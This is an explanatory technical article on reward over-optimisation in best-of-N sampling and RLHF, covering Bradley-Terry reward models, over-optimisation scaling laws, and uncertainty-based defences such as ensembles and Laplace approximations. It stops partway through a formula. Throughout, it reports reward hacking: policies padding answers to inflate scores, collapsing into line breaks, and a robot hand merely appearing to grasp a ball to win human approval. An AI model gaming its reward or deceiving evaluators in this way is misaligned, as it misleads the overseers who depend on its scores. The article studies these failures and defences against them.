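# Reward over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling and RLHF, and the defence of staying where the reward model is confident

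## Background: optimising a language model against a learned reward

Developers can improve a language model by favouring the outputs that a second, learned model scores highly. This reward model approximates human judgement, and some of its scores are wrong. A little optimisation against it usually improves the answers, but too much can cause reward over-optimisation, in which the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. One family of defences estimates how far off each output's score may be, then excludes, penalises or discounts the outputs whose scores are least certain.

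A language model can be treated as a policy, π(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible response y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimisation, usually one already trained to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations. The reward model gives each response a score called the proxy reward, r(x, y). The true reward is the quality that this score is meant to estimate, and it is impractical to measure often enough to optimise directly.

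### Fitting scores to comparisons

No formula measures helpfulness or tone, and ideal answers are slow and expensive to write. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a main reason for learning a reward from comparisons. Each record in a comparison dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. For example, PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, includes a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that reply.

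To turn these records into scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

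The reward model is normally a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to maximise the average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Each step raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

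The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction. A score of 8 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero before they could compare the models.

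*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry likelihood provides no estimate of uncertainty. It gives a response a single number whether that response resembles thousands of training examples or none. In an experiment in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten reward models trained independently on the same data with the same settings gave varying scores to the same response. A developer who had trained only one of them would not have seen this variation. The scores vary partly because reward models typically train on hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less data than is used to train the language models they score.

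### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model's parameters alone. For each prompt, best-of-N sampling works as follows:

1. Draw N responses independently from the reference policy.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return the response with the highest proxy reward and discard the others.

Best-of-N sampling requires N generations for every answer, but a larger N gives a better chance of finding a strong response, provided the reward model scores that response above the others.

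N also sets how far the procedure departs from the reference policy. This is usually measured by the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses y drawn from the optimised policy π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives zero at N = 1, about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and about 5.9 at N = 1,000. The divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so even N = 60,000 gives only about 10 nats.

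A small departure from the reference policy, measured in nats, can still make rare mistakes common. Suppose that one in a thousand responses from the reference policy is bad but scores higher than any good response. A single draw produces such a response 0.1% of the time. With the same reward model, best-of-N sampling returns one for about 10% of prompts at N = 100 and about 63% at N = 1,000.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

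Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself, so that a single draw already tends to score well. Starting from the reference policy, training seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected proxy reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalises drift away from the reference policy, weighted by a positive number β. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and gain reward by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

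This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the two terms combine into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt), where

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt. In words, the optimum takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its proxy reward divided by β.

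That exponential also applies to any error in the reward. With β = 1, a response that the reward model overrates by three points gains a factor of about 20 in probability relative to a correctly scored response. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 400. Lowering β therefore increases the proxy reward but also magnifies the reward model's mistakes.

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so developers train the policy gradually towards the optimum. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes responses more probable if they did better than a second network, the value function, predicted. PPO clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability to limit how far each update moves the policy.

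Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage of (r − μ)/s, where r is the response's reward, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage scales the update, which uses the same clipping as PPO, along with a KL penalty.

### Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues quote Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's average error on ordinary responses may be small, but optimisation selects the responses with the highest proxy reward, including those whose score most exceeds their true reward. As the policy shifts towards these responses, it also produces text that was rare or absent in the comparison data. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is little guarantee that the reward model will be accurate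 on this out-of-distribution text. Many researchers call the result reward hacking.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case study in which a prompt asks for a "brief and practical tip" and the policy produces four responses. One is short and useful, and the reward model gives it 8.0. Another, despite the request for brevity, is padded with bold type and repeated buzzwords, and it gets 20.0. The padded response raises the group mean to 9.0, so GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. The update therefore makes the good response less likely and the padded one more likely.

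Over-optimisation can cause cruder failures than padding. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a policy trained only on the scores of a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. The policy's responses collapsed around the thirtieth iteration, and it answered a school problem about the equation |2n − 7| = 3 with nothing but line breaks.

### Too little data, or judges who disagree

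*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in a score. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge and can be reduced with better data or better models, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being scored and remains however much data is collected. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) applies this distinction to reward models, treating ambiguity in the human judgements as aleatoric and the reward model's own uncertainty as epistemic.

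The Bradley-Terry probability cannot serve as the missing error bar, because it can be one half for two different reasons. Readers may be evenly split, for example between a terse and a thorough answer to a question, and ten thousand more comparisons would only confirm that split. Or the reward model may have too little relevant data, for example when the question is in Welsh and the comparison data contain hardly any Welsh. In that case, a few thousand Welsh comparisons might settle which answer people prefer.

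The usual training data make the two harder to tell apart. Hahami and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry loss treats a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% confidence as the same label, "A won". When annotators disagree, researchers must also decide whose reward the model should learn before estimating anything. Liu and colleagues list as candidates an average over everybody, a separate reward for each subgroup, a personal reward and a robust compromise. The standard formula assumes that all annotators share one reward.

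Epistemic uncertainty matters most for over-optimisation because it should be large where comparison data are sparse, and optimisation tends to move the policy into those regions. *RewardUQ* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to the reward model learning from a finite sample of the vast domain of natural language. Hahami and colleagues make the defence conditional on the estimated variance tracking epistemic uncertainty.

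### The idea of the defence

The reward model gives no error bar, so the defence estimates the uncertainty of each proxy reward, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models. It then acts on a low estimate of the reward where the uncertainty is large, a principle called pessimism. Suppose the padded tip's reward of 20.0 has an uncertainty of 15 and the short tip's 8.0 has an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 5 for the padded tip and 7 for the short tip, so the short tip wins. A developer can subtract such a penalty, refuse every response whose uncertainty is above a threshold, or give uncertain responses less weight in training. These methods work only if the uncertainty is large where the reward is too high. They do nothing about an overrated response whose estimated uncertainty is small, and they may discard an excellent response that is merely unusual.

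### Where learned rewards remain in use in 2026

For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by checking the answer automatically. A program can compare a calculation's result with the known solution or run code against tests. Liu and colleagues regard these verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF because such rewards capture a narrow notion of quality and miss helpfulness, safety, tone and style. Even within mathematics, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes proof correctness and answers with many equivalent forms as hard to capture in a rule.

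Published training recipes now devote most of their reinforcement learning to checkable tasks and leave preferences until the end. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran the main stage on verifiable rewards, then trained on software engineering tasks, and applied RLHF last to improve instruction following, robustness and interaction quality. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, uses a similar order, starting with the rewards that are hardest to game and ending with the preference reward, to shorten the time the model spends optimising a reward it can game. The preference stage still raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

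The reward model in that last stage is now often generative rather than scalar, meaning that a language model writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models altogether. It uses rules and test cases where they suffice, and elsewhere the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps both kinds for tasks such as writing, role-play and translation, and reports that the outcome reward model gives steadier scores but is easier to exploit than the generative one.

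A generative judge is still a learned proxy, and developers still add safeguards when they use one. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used such a judge to compare each response with a fixed reference answer, and converted the judge's confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. It also penalised length and gave zero reward to any response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language.

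## Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for the human judge

To find out how much a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its outputs get worse, researchers have to measure the true reward during optimisation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early attempt to do this with human judges. The researchers trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL penalties. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One policy, at a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, wrote long, poor summaries that still gave the rough gist of the post.

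An experiment like this yields a few points on a curve. Fitting a formula takes many more, and neighbouring points differ so little that each one needs many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a gold reward model in place of human labellers.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. The researchers treated its score as the true reward. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and they always labelled the one with the higher gold-model score as preferred. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

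Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. The gold score on a single prompt is much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

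### How far best-of-N moves the policy

The researchers plotted these scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates this divergence with a simple case. If a procedure keeps sampling until a response falls in some chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Accepting only the top 1% of responses therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

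The formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, comes from a footnote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Let u be the reference policy's probability of drawing a response that ranks below a given one by proxy reward. If no single response has a noticeable probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random draw. The highest u among N draws then has density N u^(N−1). This density is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-N to its probability under the reference policy, so the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm, log N + (N − 1) log u, over the winning responses. The average of log u over these responses is −1/N, which gives the formula.

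The last column below gives d, the square root of the KL divergence.

| N | log N | (N − 1)/N | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The formula is exact only if no response has a noticeable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most raise the better answer's probability from one half to one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N. The formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest response. At N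 = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about five in a billion. Paragraphs of varied text can meet that condition, but one-word answers usually cannot.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple functions of d fit the gold score R. For best-of-N sampling,

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

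The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. In the best-of-N law, α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers do not expect it to hold very close to the starting point.

Each peak lies where the derivative is zero. For best-of-N, α − 2βd = 0 gives d = α/(2β), and substituting this into the law gives a peak score of α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the position of the maximum, although one caption in the paper labels it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0 gives d = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak score of β exp(α/β − 1).

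Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples. With these values, then, best-of-N alone could not in practice wipe out the whole benefit. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because further training steps can keep increasing the divergence.

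The best-of-N law passed an unusually strict test. The researchers chose its form using data up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. Although the sample count grew 60-fold, d grew by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, so the test provides little evidence about much larger distances. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. It extrapolated well from small to larger divergences, but the researchers had already seen the later data when they chose its form. They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. Developers can observe only the proxy reward, so they cannot directly use the laws to locate the peak gold score in a training run.

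### What raises the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the whole improvement came from the smaller β, which raises the peak and moves it further from the initial policy.

Training the proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the trends in α and β were less clear. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons brought it to 0.655.

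Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the stronger policy did not exploit the reward model faster in this experiment. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

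### Why a nat in one method is not a nat in another

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and over-optimised at much larger divergences. Best-of-N picks among responses from the initial policy, and its divergence grows with log N. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

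Some of that movement has nothing to do with reward, because a policy can change its wording in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding very few nats. A limit of 10 nats can therefore be strict for one algorithm and loose for another.

The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher gold peak. In the earlier summarisation experiments, human labellers similarly rated best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally at the same average proxy reward, although PPO had moved further from the starting policy.

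### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence from the initial policy, but the gold score there was the same as that of an unpenalised run at the same divergence, so in effect the penalty stopped training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They had mostly kept PPO's default settings, and PPO itself limits how fast the policy changes.

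If the finding holds more widely, relying on divergence alone has a weakness. Early stopping works if the developer knows where the gold reward peaks, but without a gold model the developer sees only the proxy reward, which is still rising at that point. The penalty is also the same for any two moves of equal divergence, even if one leads to familiar text and the other to text that the reward model has never seen. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing it. This is one motive for restrictions based on how uncertain the reward model is about each score.

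Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes KL penalties as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Some recent large training runs omit the penalty, but one that the *Wasserstein* paper cites used rule-based rewards, so it is weak evidence that training against a learned reward model is safe without a penalty.

### Fresh comparisons between rounds

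Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's own responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Split a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, and assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The total gain is then k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which equals

d(α − β log d + β log k)

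The extra term, βd log k, grows by less with each round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from three to four adds 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds directly, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million, and proxies with 70 and 160 million. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though a small amount remained after the fourth in every design. Most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. This also breaks the assumption of constant coefficients, because each reward model learns from more data than the last. The slowing gains broadly agree with the logarithm but do not confirm the formula.

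### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula for the optimal RLHF policy so that β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) serves as an implicit reward, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. DPO then fits this reward to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

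Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarisation data with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the dataset's summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with a weak KL constraint peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

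The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The results support the hump and the use of d, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better.

Model size had a strong effect here. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. This need not conflict with the earlier result on policy size, because in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are less prone to over-optimisation.

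Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the trained policy. Suppose a dataset contains only two comparisons, one in which response A beats B and one in which B beats A. If the reference policy favours neither, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy gives A and B equal probability. The policy can give each a half, or it can give each almost nothing and put nearly everything on a third response, C, that never appears in the data. Real datasets cover a minute fraction of possible responses, which leaves ample room for probability to shift to text that nobody compared.

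### How much divergence the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up that question with a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant, and the developer knows only the results of M comparisons. Any policy within K nats of the reference policy then improves the average gold reward by at most

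σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Both limits arise because the best of m independent normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Using K nats is roughly like choosing the best of e^K responses, which gives σ√(2K). This is proportional to d, as is the first part of the best-of-N curve. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only about 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt, so the developer cannot expect to do better than the best of those.

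The budget K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve a gain of the same form, up to a constant, with log(p√(2M)) as the data limit. For large M, this limit is about half the upper one, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by between 1.2 and 2.3 nats.

This theory explains why gold reward has a ceiling, but not why it falls beyond it. In the proof that such gains are achievable, the proxy reward equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so having more options cannot hurt a policy that optimises it. Gold reward declines only if the proxy is worse than this, and how steeply it declines depends on how noisy the proxy's scores are and how common extreme errors are.

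To test the dependence on data, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for each reward model, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, but log M did about as well, at 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels were noiseless. Under either formula, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data.

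The researchers also tested the optimal KL-penalised policy, but they approximated it by reweighting samples from the reference policy. They suggest testing actual policy training and human preferences next.

### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model makes true reward easy to measure by defining it as another network's output, but that output can be wrong. In the riddle example, the pothole answer scored 0.55 under the gold model and the sponge scored 0.48, so the proxy's choice of the pothole counted as an improvement, even though most people would prefer the sponge. Any mistake that the proxy and the gold model share counts as quality in the experiment.

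The proxy and gold models are likely to share mistakes when they are similar. Gao and colleagues used the same GPT-3 architecture for both, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Researchers who later tested ensembles and other defences in this set-up usually kept the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size imitates the gap between human preferences and what a finite network can capture. The set-up reproduces errors that come from a proxy being too small or having too little data, but it cannot reproduce a bias that both networks have.

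The set-up also leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want, so over-optimisation that exploits this difference never appears on a gold-model curve. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The people watching preferred those attempts, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded them.

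People are also less consistent than a gold model that always picks the response it scores higher. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AlpacaFarm* that this inconsistency affects whether over-optimisation appears. They trained and evaluated policies with three kinds of judge: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose training labels they flipped at random 25% of the time. Win rates eventually fell with the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. The single prompt also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

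The GPT-4 prompt seemed a good substitute by the usual test, agreeing with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. But it was more consistent than people. Its separate judgements of the same comparison differed from their majority at a rate of 0.10, compared with 0.35 for people. Dubois and colleagues suggest that human inconsistency degrades the reward model and so contributes to over-optimisation. Noise cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even with perfectly consistent labels. But noise may well make the gold score peak earlier, in which case experiments with a consistent gold model would understate the risk of optimising against the same number of human comparisons.

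Human judgements may also become less reliable as optimisation proceeds. In the summarisation experiments, two labellers agreed on 71% of pairs written by a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and on 60% of pairs written by a model of the same size trained with human feedback. The second figure has a standard error of six percentage points, and agreement may have been lower only because those pairs were closer in quality. A gold model would label both sets with perfect consistency.

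## How reward uncertainty is estimated, and whether it flags wrong scores

A single Bradley-Terry model gives a reward but does not estimate how uncertain that reward is. Researchers estimate this uncertainty by comparing several reward models, measuring how unfamiliar a response is to one reward model, or training a model to predict the spread of human ratings. These methods require very different amounts of resources, and they do not all estimate the same kind of uncertainty.

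### Disagreement among separate reward models

The most common estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble. A developer trains K reward models on the same comparisons, scores each response with all of them, and computes the mean and the standard deviation:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σ r_k(x, y)

u(x, y) = √( Σ (r_k(x, y) − r(x, y))² / (K − 1) )

If three ensemble members score a response 6, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the uncertainty is 1. Scores of 2, 7 and 12 have the same mean but an uncertainty of 5. The members should agree on responses like those in the data, because the comparisons constrain those scores, and should extrapolate differently on unfamiliar responses.

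Identical training runs would produce identical ensemble members, so the developer has to vary the runs. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each member a new random final layer and its own version of the data, in which each comparison counted either twice or not at all. They then trained all the layers of each network.

Some of the resulting disagreement is meaningless, because the Bradley-Terry loss lets each model's scores shift by a constant. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* measured this with ten reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses covering chat, safety and reasoning. The scores ran from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance of the chosen response's score across the ten models averaged 4.71, a spread of about two points, but the variance of its lead over the rejected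 response averaged only 0.09. Most of the disagreement therefore cancelled out when the two responses were compared. On chat prompts the variances were 4.22 and 2.37, so more of the disagreement was about how the responses compared.

These shifts can hide how much the members disagree about a particular response. Suppose the members' constants have a standard deviation of 2. Without the constants, one response's score varies across members with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another's with a standard deviation of 1. With them, the standard deviations are 2.00 and 2.24, so a tenfold difference in uncertainty shrinks to 12%. *RewardUQ* counters this with a training penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pulls every member's scores towards a common centre of zero.

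### Cheaper ensembles

Separate reward models take a lot of storage and computation. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, put the storage for ten reward models of 2 billion parameters at about 90 gigabytes. Scoring one response also means running all ten models, and in reinforcement learning they all have to stay in memory alongside the policy. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that this pushes developers towards smaller reward models, which are easier to over-optimise.

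A reward model has a large body that turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which a small final layer, the head, turns into a score. An ensemble can share one body and have several heads. With ten heads on one body, Banerjee and colleagues cut the storage to 9.34 gigabytes, trained only 20,480 parameters and needed a single forward pass. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used three heads, trained the body as well as the heads, and took the lowest score as the reward. One pass through the data was enough to train this model, whereas they gave each member of a conventional ensemble three passes.

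Sharing the body limits how much the members can disagree. If the body gives a padded answer almost the same embedding as a thorough one, every head scores them almost equally, so the disagreement stays low.

Giving each ensemble member its own low-rank adapters (LoRA) throughout the network allows more variety, because the members can produce different embeddings. Each adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The developer stores only one full model plus the adapters, but each response still needs a forward pass for every member, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a serious bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

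Monte Carlo dropout creates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a single network. *RewardUQ* applies it to DPO, where the trained policy also serves as the reward model. It draws 20 random masks, uses each to blank out part of the embedding just before the final layer, and takes the standard deviation of the 20 implicit rewards as the uncertainty estimate.

### Distance from the training data in the last layer

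Zhang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Its score is φᵀe, where e is the response's embedding and φ is the head's list of weights. They argue that the body learned general features from a vast amount of text, whereas φ depends entirely on the comparison data, so it is less reliable for embeddings unlike those in that data. Their estimate is

u(x, y) = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ e_i e_iᵀ

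The sum runs over the embeddings of all responses in the comparison data. The small constant λ makes M invertible. Apart from λ and scaling, M is the covariance of those embeddings, measured around zero instead of their mean. The factor b sets the overall scale.

For example, suppose that b and λ equal 1, and that 99 training responses have the embedding (1, 0) and three have (0, 1). M is then a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one at (0, 1) has √(1/4) = 0.5. A response at (0, 3), which has more of the rarer feature than any training response, has an uncertainty of √(9/4) = 1.5.

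Assuming an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues prove that the score's error is, with high probability, at most this uncertainty plus a constant. The constant accounts for error in the body, but it is the same for every response, so it can't be used to identify which responses have misleading embeddings. Neither this estimate nor an ensemble with a shared body detects errors caused by such embeddings.

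The sum in M also treats each response separately, although the training data consist of comparisons. Suppose that all 99 comparisons are between a response at (1, 1) and one at (0, 1). The two responses never differ in the second feature, so the labels carry no information about its weight. The formula nevertheless gives the direction (0, 1) an uncertainty of 0.10, lower than the 0.14 for (1, 0). If M instead sums over the differences between paired embeddings, the uncertainty is correctly higher for (0, 1), at 1.0, than for (1, 0), at 0.1. *RewardUQ* uses differences in its version of the method.

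Estimating uncertainty this way takes little extra computation or memory. The developer inverts M once, and with embeddings of 4,096 numbers the inverse takes up about 67 megabytes. Each response then needs its ordinary forward pass and one multiplication by the inverse.

### Laplace approximations

A Bayesian reward model considers every setting of the weights that fits the comparisons reasonably well. If these settings give a response very different scores, its reward is uncertain. The Laplace approximation estimates this spread from one trained model:

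1. Train the reward model as usual, with a mild preference for small weights, to find the best-fitting weights θ*.
2. Compute the curvature H, a matrix describing how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from θ*.
3. Treat the weights as normally distributed around θ* with covariance H⁻¹, so that steep curvature means little uncertainty about the weights.
4. For each response, compute the gradient g of its score with respect to the weights. The variance of the score is gᵀH⁻¹g.

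*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied this to the adapter weights of a reward model with 70 million parameters. It did so after ordinary training, so the scores did not change. In the paper's example of a response that should have a wide error bar, an over-optimised policy was asked to name a company that gives back to the community and drifted into repeating "ensure quality and quality". The response's proxy reward was 7.1 and its gold score was −0.9.

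If only the head's weights are uncertain, the gradient g is the embedding e, and the method reduces to a last-layer formula. The curvature becomes

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(e_w − e_l)(e_w − e_l)ᵀ

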